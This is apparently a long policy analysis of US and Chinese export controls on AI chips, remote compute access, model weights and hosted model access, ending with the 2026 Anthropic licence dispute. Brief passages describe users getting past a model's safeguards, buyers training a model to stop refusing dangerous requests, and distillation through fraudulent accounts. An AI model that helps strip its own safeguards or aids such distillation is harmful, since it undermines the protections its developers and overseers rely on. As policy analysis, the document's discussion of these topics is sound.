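Officials appear to have written the new limits around particular products. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the 21,000 line. The tariff note that Gomsa (2026) reprints is even clearer evidence, since it covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, which fits the MI325X, and between 14,000 and 17,500, which fits the H200. Because the numbers seem to have been chosen to fit existing chips, they are little help in deciding what to do about the next one.

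Meanwhile, a drafting accident had opened a gap in the controls on Chinese companies outside China. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they were. The AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement to another part of the regulations, and when the bureau stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. The bureau answered a year later, on 31 May 2026. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) explains that a licence is still required if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China.

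The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already had, but did not define the phrase. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says it is unclear how many chips had been shipped in the meantime.

### Counting computing power by the data centre

A Chinese company could also rent chips instead of buying them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent contracted for 15,000 through a Japanese provider, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*.

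The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 narrows the older position. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same requirement applies to re-exports and in-country transfers of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case.

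"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. With the H100's figure, that comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This is about 95 servers of eight chips each. About 330 B200s reach the same total, so the line allows fewer chips with every new generation. Counted at the B200's rating, INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the line, and Tencent's 15,000 would total about 45 times the line.

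TPP measures speed, however, so a customer can make up for having fewer chips by running them longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek said that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. A data centre with 760 H100s could do the same work in about five months. The threshold would slow a company working at the frontier, but it wouldn't keep anyone from repeating what others did two years earlier.

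Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes three features meant to prevent evasion:

- **Linked data centres.** Sites count together if a network joins them so that they share work and copy data as one system. An operator that rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia is below the line at each site, but exceeds it at 14.2 million TPP if the two are linked.
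- **Later changes of use.** Suppose a data centre bought its chips legally for European customers and now wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. It needs a licence before it switches, even if it had no part in the original export.
- **No de minimis level.** Covered American chips count even when a foreign manufacturer has built them into its own servers, however small their share of the value.

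These provisions still leave a gap, because a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators without any of them exceeding the threshold. Training one model across these sites would be slow, but the work of answering users' questions is easy to divide among them. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training home and run their models overseas.

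The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays. These systems can run on the same chips as a chatbot, so an operator has to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties, including import restrictions. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its entry for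 model weights.

### How many chips get through?

In December 2025 US prosecutors announced a case against a network in Texas that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Customs forms had similarly described Iraq's gyroscopes as "micromotors".

The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of also sending chips on to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean authorities inspected it together. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

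Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. When the new rule came out that month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) made the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

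The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. AIAIAI.FYI reports a SemiAnalysis calculation that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip accounts for 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. Even if the true number is half that, smuggling has supplied a substantial part of China's computing power.

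Black-market prices suggest that chips are nevertheless in short supply. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack with Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. Tighter enforcement could explain the rise, but so could growing demand.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

There is little direct evidence that the controls have affected China's models. Their effect on the cloud business is easier to see. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion in cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the November rule came out, AIAIAI.FYI reports. This shows that companies took the rule seriously, though some of the customers may find other suppliers.

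Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, is ambiguous evidence about whether the controls work. Its strength might suggest that they don't matter much, but in July 2026 a White House official, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had trained it on Nvidia servers in Thailand and had copied abilities from an American model, according to Gear Live. If that is true, the model shows how valuable the American chips were and how easily Moonshot could get access to them. No court has tested the allegation.

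Chinese developers can also turn to Huawei's chips, but SemiAnalysis reported that using them had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. It also reported that DeepSeek was still answering most requests on Western hardware at the time. Training on new chips is difficult because a fault in one chip can interrupt the work of thousands of others.

Supporters of selling the H200 to China hoped the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds no sign of this. China seems determined to build its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips, which weakens both the argument for sales and the argument that controls drive China to build substitutes.

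The controls have very probably left Chinese companies with less computing power than they would otherwise have bought. Any estimate of how many months this has set back the quality of their models is still a guess, because the companies have also become better at using the chips they have.

### Checking where a chip is

ABC News reports that several bills before the US Senate would tighten the controls, and that one would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure they aren't diverted. The simplest way to do this is to inspect the servers in person. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can check a random sample. If a tenth of the servers are missing, a sample of 30 will reveal at least one missing server with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. But the inspector needs permission from the host country, and an operator with enough warning could borrow servers for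 the day.

A remote check would time a chip's reply to a trusted server to work out how far away the chip could be. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and a smuggler can't speed them up, so a reply that takes 5 milliseconds for the round trip must come from within 500 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, a chip across the border in Malaysia can pass this test, but a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

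This method has weaknesses too. Someone who extracts a chip's key can use it to answer from Malaysia while the chip runs in China. A chip may also stop answering because a smuggler disconnected it or because it broke, so a missing response would justify an inspection but wouldn't prove a crime. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built broadly similar software that customers could choose to install. Smugglers presumably won't install it, so the check would have to be compulsory to catch them. Even then, it would show where a chip is but not who is using it, so it would not have flagged Tencent's rented Blackwells.

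### Easier to ration than gyroscopes

Few companies make AI chips, whereas motion sensors come from many companies through many distributors. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips and depends on a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, so the US can control the chips by requiring those factories to check their customers. A factory must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under export classification 3A090.a unless an approved designer vouches for its performance or it has too few transistors (the basic limit is 30 billion). Nvidia can also impose its own conditions, and Downing reports that it set its cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese business. Nvidia has less control once a reseller has the servers. Investigators also lost track of the sensors in Russian drones once resellers had them.

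Large AI projects are also hard to hide. A missile manufacturer can hide a year's supply of gyroscopes in a storeroom, but 100,000 H100s need roughly 150 megawatts, along with buildings and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Visibility helps much less near the November rule's threshold of 760 H100s, which use only about one megawatt and would fit unnoticed in an ordinary commercial data centre.

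The biggest difference between controlling AI chips and controlling guidance technology is quantity. A single good gyroscope can be used in a missile, so guidance controls are written mainly for individual parts. One H100 is of little use for training a frontier model, and a government can tolerate missing some chips if it stops most large clusters. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the change as a move from blocking separate shipments to managing computing power as companies accumulate and use it. That requires data-centre operators to keep track of their customers' owners, their links to other sites and every change of use for as long as the chips are running.

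## Can model weights be put on a control list?

Chip controls affect who can train a powerful model, but not who gets a copy once someone has trained it. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, so anyone who obtains the weights skips the most expensive step. The United States has tried once to require licenses for exporting weights, through entry 4E091 on the Commerce Department's control list. It never enforced the entry and has since deleted it.

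### The terms of entry 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security created the entry for "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps its weights private. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance among the dangers that prompted the rule.

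The entry, as quoted by Hogan Lovells, covered the "parameters" of a model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". An operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that the bureau considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. The threshold was about double what the most advanced models of the time had needed, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong essay. If so, the entry was aimed at the next generation of models.

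Exporting these weights to any country required a licence, and officials would review every application with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). An exception let companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries send weights almost anywhere except arms-embargoed countries, provided that the site storing them met security conditions.

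The rule also applied to weights trained abroad. American law already claimed authority over some goods that foreign factories make with American equipment. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) extends this authority by treating a data centre with advanced chips as a factory and the weights as its product. An Indian company that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in Mumbai would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Dubai.

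Several kinds of weights were exempt:

- **Published weights.** The entry didn't cover open-weight models at all.
- **Closed models weaker than the best open one.** The entry exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could simply download the better one.
- **Closed models built on open ones.** These stayed exempt unless the extra training came to more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or more than 25% of the total.

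The bureau gave up enforcing the rule in May 2025 and formally removed the entry in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster explains. The rule's text shows how officials thought a control on weights should work, but there are no licences, refusals or prosecutions to judge it by.

### Three invented models

Suppose an American company trains a closed chatbot with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. A common rule of thumb multiplies the two numbers together and then by six:

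6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The entry covers these weights. The company could copy them to its own secure servers in Japan under the exception for allies. It would need a licence to sell a copy to a Brazilian bank, and officials would refuse that licence by default.

Now suppose another developer publishes a stronger model, trained with 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A start-up trains it further on private medical records and keeps the result closed. The start-up needs no licence if this takes 10²⁵ operations, about 6% of the model's total training, but the entry applies if it takes 6 × 10²⁵, about 27%. The open release also removes the control on the first company's chatbot, because the chatbot is now weaker than a model anyone can download.

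The third model is a tiny one that an arms manufacturer trains on labelled aerial photographs so that a cruise missile can match its camera images to a stored map. Training takes 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of the threshold, so entry 4E091 doesn't cover the model, even though it is the only one of the three built for a weapon.

An official with a copy of the chatbot's weights could not have checked the first calculation, because the file shows the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. If the developer had used 10 trillion tokens instead of 50 trillion, the file would be the same size, but training would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. A laboratory can measure a gyroscope's drift, but the evidence for how many operations went into training a model is in the developer's own records.

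### How the threshold aged

A threshold based on training operations also loses its meaning as developers learn to get more out of each operation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used the results of 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then related capability to training compute:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

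*C* is the model's capability, *F* the number of training operations and *b* the quality of the training methods. The constant *k* measures how much capability a developer gains from more computing alone. Ho and colleagues estimated it at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. For capability to stay constant, ln *F* must therefore fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, so the number of operations needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year.

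Matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would then take 10²⁶ ÷ 6*ᵗ* operations after *t* years. The table shows the operations needed at different rates of improvement.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Ninefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²³ |

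The threefold rate is an older estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it to argue that governments would have to monitor a growing amount of computing power, or a large amount from the start, because developers need less and less computing power to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues found the ninefold rate when they followed the models with the best training methods at each date, instead of the most capable models. At the sixfold rate, a developer could match the original threshold model with less than 4% of the operations by the time the government deleted the entry.

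These figures are very uncertain. Estimates from the separate Llama families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and the method assumes that small and large models benefit equally. More recent evidence does not suggest that sixfold is too high. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Greater computing power could explain part of this acceleration.

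Anthropic has since said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). So the entry, had it survived, would have missed some of the models it was meant to cover. It might still have covered the largest. In a reply on backslashN's Shortform (2026), a LessWrong thread about the news, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement doesn't rule out Anthropic's biggest models having used more.

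Nesov had guessed that one group of Claude models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but lowered the guess after the announcement. If a careful outsider can misjudge whether a well-known model exceeds the threshold, a licensing officer would have had little chance of spotting a false declaration.

The entry's effective threshold could rise automatically but not fall. Each stronger open-weight model would have exempted more closed models, even though better training methods were a reason to lower the threshold. The exemption also depended on how officials compared models. If they counted operations, as they did for the main threshold, an inefficiently trained open model could have exempted much better closed models.

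### Would a lower number help?

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had called a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish also said that the higher threshold had left the incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. These thresholds determine which developers have safety duties, not who needs an export licence, but they measure training compute as export thresholds do and become outdated in the same way.

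If efficiency improves sixfold a year, cutting the threshold to a tenth offsets only about 15 months of progress. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would bring more companies under the controls.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is already too low. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts leading models at around 10²⁷ operations and expects the lower threshold to burden small developers while well-funded laboratories absorb the cost. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that an Anthropic draft bill with the 10²⁵ threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

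Sacks made these remarks before Anthropic's disclosure, which makes 10²⁷ look too high for many leading models. He is still probably right that a fixed threshold will cover more companies every year, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Whether that is a mistake depends on the threshold's purpose. A start-up that trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2028 may well have a better one than the leading laboratories had in 2026. The control should cover that start-up if the concern is what a model can do, but not if the aim is to protect a technological lead.

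### When a model counts as military software

The purpose tests that govern autopilot software also apply to AI models of any size. SIPRI notes that algorithms, training data and finished models can all count as "software" or "technology" under existing lists. The difficulty is connecting them to a listed item.

A general chatbot rarely has such a connection. Its developer didn't specially design it for missiles or any other particular use. It might help an engineer find a mistake in navigation code, but being useful isn't enough, because the technology has to be "required" for the controlled performance. SIPRI reaches the same conclusion about basic machine-learning algorithms, which have so many applications that they would usually fail the test even when the finished model is on a list.

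By contrast, the maker of the cruise missile's camera model chose the images, labelled them for one task and tested the model on a particular weapon, so the model would very probably count as specially designed software if the missile's guidance equipment is listed. SIPRI suggests looking for such evidence at each stage of development. A developer's purpose is hard to tell from raw data but becomes clearer once the data is selected and labelled. Many arms producers assemble or commission their own data sets, which leaves records of what a model was for.

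Most hard cases lie between these two. Suppose a company takes a general open-weight model and trains it for a week on radar images so that it can pick targets for a listed missile. The word "modified" should cover the adapted copy, while the original stays uncontrolled. The company might not need to send the whole model. Developers often store such changes in a separate file, perhaps a hundredth the size of the original, which the recipient can add to a copy downloaded from a public site. If the company sent only that file, the file would be the controlled item.

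If the buyer adapts the model, the seller has exported only a general product. SIPRI accepts that controls can't cover every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. A catch-all control can still apply when the seller knows about a forbidden use.

Governments have not agreed on which other military uses of AI are dangerous enough to justify refusing an export. SIPRI recommends that they name these uses, for example fully autonomous weapons, and publish guidance on how they interpret "required" and "specially designed". It also proposes new list entries for specific sensitive technologies such as facial recognition. These entries would be easier to apply than 4E091 because they define the technology by its task, but they would not cover a general model that performs that task among thousands of others.

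### Weights that anyone can download

The American rule exempted weights that were already public. It also provided that none of its data-centre conditions would "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company that couldn't get a licence to sell its weights to a bank in Brazil could therefore have posted them online, where anyone could download them, including the Chinese armed forces.

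*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that exemptions like this made the rule largely symbolic. That seems too strong, because publishing the weights of a leading model means giving up much of the income from it, and few companies would do that to avoid an export licence. But the control did depend on companies having a commercial reason to keep the weights of their best models secret. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes that closed models had historically been more advanced than open ones. A control on closed weights achieves less as that gap narrows.

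The usual reasons for the public-domain exclusion do not apply equally well to weights. Licensing the export of a published model would be as futile as licensing the export of the open-source autopilots. The free-speech argument is weaker for weights, because the court in *Junger* was protecting source code, which programmers write and read to exchange ideas. Nobody can read billions of computer-generated numbers in that way. A developer could reply, however, that other researchers learn a great deal by studying them.

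The Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models in July 2026, after a new Chinese one drew attention in Washington. Most of the industry opposed restrictions in an open letter organised by Nvidia, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed some days later. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, had not signed by the end of the month. It said it opposed a ban, but Masnick thinks the restrictions it favours would remove most of what makes open models useful.

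China is somewhat stricter about publication. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. A Chinese laboratory would apparently still need permission to publish a restricted model for the first time, whereas the American entry let developers publish without it.

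The draft would also cover deploying a restricted model on servers abroad, but it would not cover giving foreigners access through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. But exporters don't have the usual grace period. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), they must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

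Simplified licensing gives the Chinese government a chance to stop a release before anyone has a copy, which is the only time stopping it can work. But officials would have to judge each model before anyone outside the laboratory had studied it.

### Testing what the model can do

A control list could instead set a threshold for dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one kind of test, in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. Researchers then measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate. This kind of threshold wouldn't go out of date when training became more efficient, because a model that helps a novice make a weapon is equally dangerous however much it cost to train.

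Such a test is much less precise than measuring a gyroscope. Suppose 10 out of 100 novices succeed without the model and 25 out of 100 succeed with it. The difference is 15 percentage points, but with groups of this size the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. An official applying a limit of 10 points could not be confident whether the model exceeded it. Larger groups would reduce the error, but few exporters could afford them for each new version.

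Automated tests are cheaper, but Ho and colleagues note that most of them become too easy for new models within years or even months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Scores depend on the instructions, tools and computing time the tester gives the model, so a list entry would have to specify all three.

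The buyer can also change the model after the test. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. A foreign laboratory that legally bought the weaker model's weights could do some of that training itself, and could also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Testers would therefore have to judge what a competent buyer could turn the weights into.

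Pretraining loss is a closer equivalent to a gyroscope's drift rate. It is a model's average error when it predicts text it hasn't seen, before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on this measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for tracking progress.

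Loss reflects improvements in training methods, and a laboratory could measure it using the weights and a secret sample of text. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, and the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 shows how large those effects can be. An exporter would also normally ship the finished model, so inspectors would need the developer to provide the earlier version.

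The most workable arrangement is probably to use a fairly low compute threshold only to decide which models need testing, and to base the licence on the test results. A mistake about the number of operations would then force a small developer to run a test, but would not block a sale. Sacks's objection would still partly apply, because testing is expensive too.

### Guarding the file

A licence requirement doesn't stop theft, because a spy who copies the weights won't apply for a licence. The developer may not notice the theft, since it still has its own copy. Entry 4E091 came with security rules that addressed theft, and those rules are the part most worth keeping.

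According to AGORA's copy, a company using the exception to store weights outside the allied countries had to keep them on devices that no other organisation used. It had to vet staff, log how people used the system and pass a yearly outside audit. It also needed either guards patrolling around the clock or alarms that brought a response within 15 minutes. The server rooms could not have windows.

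The most original condition limited how fast data could leave. The company had to work out how much output each connection to the weights needed for its proper purpose and block anything faster. Stricter rules applied if someone could extract the whole file through the connection in six months or less. For a model that takes up one terabyte, the limit works out at:

10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

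A chatbot that sends each user 200 bytes of text a second exceeds that rate with about 320 users at once. Any popular service would therefore have had to go through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface that returned only answers. An engineer's ordinary network connection could move the same file in a few hours, so the rules focused on internal access as well as customers.

BIS gave companies a year to meet these conditions, so the deadline would have fallen in January 2026, long after the bureau had stopped enforcing the rule. Because the conditions were part of an export rule, they protected weights stored abroad but not the originals in California, which a thief would want just as much. A government could fix that without an export list by imposing the same duties, under domestic law, on everyone who holds powerful weights. It would still need a way to decide which weights are powerful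 enough to be covered.

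## Is using an AI model from abroad an export?

A foreign customer can use a closed model over the internet without receiving its weights. For years American companies assumed that this needed no export licence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required one for two models from one company, then dropped the requirement before any court could rule on it.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same underlying abilities. Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Mythos was for selected organisations, while Fable had more safeguards and was open to the public. Officials feared that users could get past the safeguards and use the models to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was.

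On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. A foreign person is anyone who isn't a US citizen or lawful resident, so the requirement applied to a Canadian in Toronto, a Canadian visiting Boston and some of the company's own engineers.

Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. An internet address shows a user's rough location but not their citizenship, and many customers build the models into their own products, so Anthropic never deals directly with those products' users. Within hours, the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

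A second letter followed on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, it lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Bove says the list includes more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time". Fable remained unavailable.

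The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

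### The two powers in the letter

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Commerce gave.

One relevant law, passed in 2018, covers emerging technologies. Under the text in GovInfo's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the president leads a regular process in which several departments identify technologies that are essential to national security. The Commerce Department then controls them, and it may start by informing a single company that it needs a licence, so it can lawfully impose such a control by letter. But the version on the legal website LegalFix limits this power to technology that the departments have identified through that process, which must include a public comment period.

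Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the June letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right about the letter, but that doesn't explain when, if ever, the departments had identified the two models as an emerging technology.

The other ground was section 744.22 of the export regulations, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025). It lets the bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few embargoed countries. Officials review these applications with a presumption of denial. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported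 abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Read literally, the section would have applied that presumption even to an application to serve a Canadian law firm, because of the risk from military intelligence in countries such as Russia.

A practical defence of the breadth is that a Russian officer would not identify himself as one when signing up. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes press reports that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which was legal. A licence requirement limited to about ten countries would have similar gaps. But this defence would also justify worldwide licensing of almost any online service with a military use,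 and the section's list of countries would then serve little purpose.

It was also unclear what Commerce was controlling. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Technology has to be required for some other item, and the letter didn't name one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights the best fit. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect its foreign engineers and hardly any customers. Some of those engineers might have been best placed to fix the safeguards.

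### What counts as a release

Even if the models are controlled technology, Anthropic needed a licence only if it was exporting them. Sending the weights to a server in Toronto would clearly be an export. Letting a foreign person inside the United States use the models would be a deemed export only if it involved a "release" of technology or source code.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release* lists two ways to release technology or source code. A foreign person can inspect an item in a way that reveals it, or people can exchange it in speech or writing. Someone who asks Fable to summarise a contract sees neither Fable's weights nor its code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the bureau explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Letting a foreign colleague fly a controlled drone usually isn't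 a release either, presumably because the colleague doesn't learn how to build one.

The bureau had also answered questions about online services in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies widely relied on them, and all three were still on its website when the letter arrived.

The first was for a company asking about rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that the provider ships nothing to the user, so the service is not subject to the export rules and the provider need not ask about nationality. But it added that an American who knows that a service will directly assist missile work in certain countries needs a licence, even if no controlled item moves. An AI company that learned that a customer in one of those countries was using its model to design a missile's guidance would therefore already need a licence, however a court interpreted the word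 "release".

The 2014 opinion is closer to the case of a chatbot. A company asked about programs that customers use on its servers without downloading them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that the company was not exporting software, since the foreign user only sends data to the server and gets processed data back. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing at the time, thought this completed the guidance for companies that sell software as a service. But the opinion also states that "there may be export of technology in this context", without specifying when.

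### Copying a model through its answers

The government's best argument that access amounts to a release is based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A rival that asks enough questions can reproduce some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. On this view, a company that sells unlimited answers is gradually releasing what the export rules are supposed to protect.

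According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic told a Senate committee in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges to distil Claude, Anthropic's family of models. That is about 1,200 exchanges per account, which a busy human user could also reach. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the total would be 29 billion tokens, or about 0.06% of the 50 trillion used to train the invented chatbot in the previous section. That is far too little to train a leading model from scratch, but it could substantially improve a model that is already good.

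Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Computers run object code, a machine-readable translation of source code. A skilled engineer can, with great effort, work back from object code to something like the source, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with a chatbot a release.

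The comparison is fair for foreign users inside the United States. It is less exact for users abroad, since sending them object code is an export of software. But the recipient of object code gets a working copy, which a Fable user does not. Distillation also takes a deliberate campaign, so it is a better reason to limit and check heavy users than to cut off a Canadian law firm. Congress also seems to be treating distillation as a security problem. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill from both parties that would have a federal standards agency write guidance on countering distillation.

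Anthropic could have countered that its model was published software, which the export rules exempt. Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible for a widely available model. But it looks weak, because customers use the model without receiving a copy they could pass on. And if letting customers use a model doesn't count as releasing it, it can hardly count as publishing it.

### The lawsuit and the bill

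Legion LegalTech, a start-up that had built its legal software on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Among other things, Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond what the 2018 export control law allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

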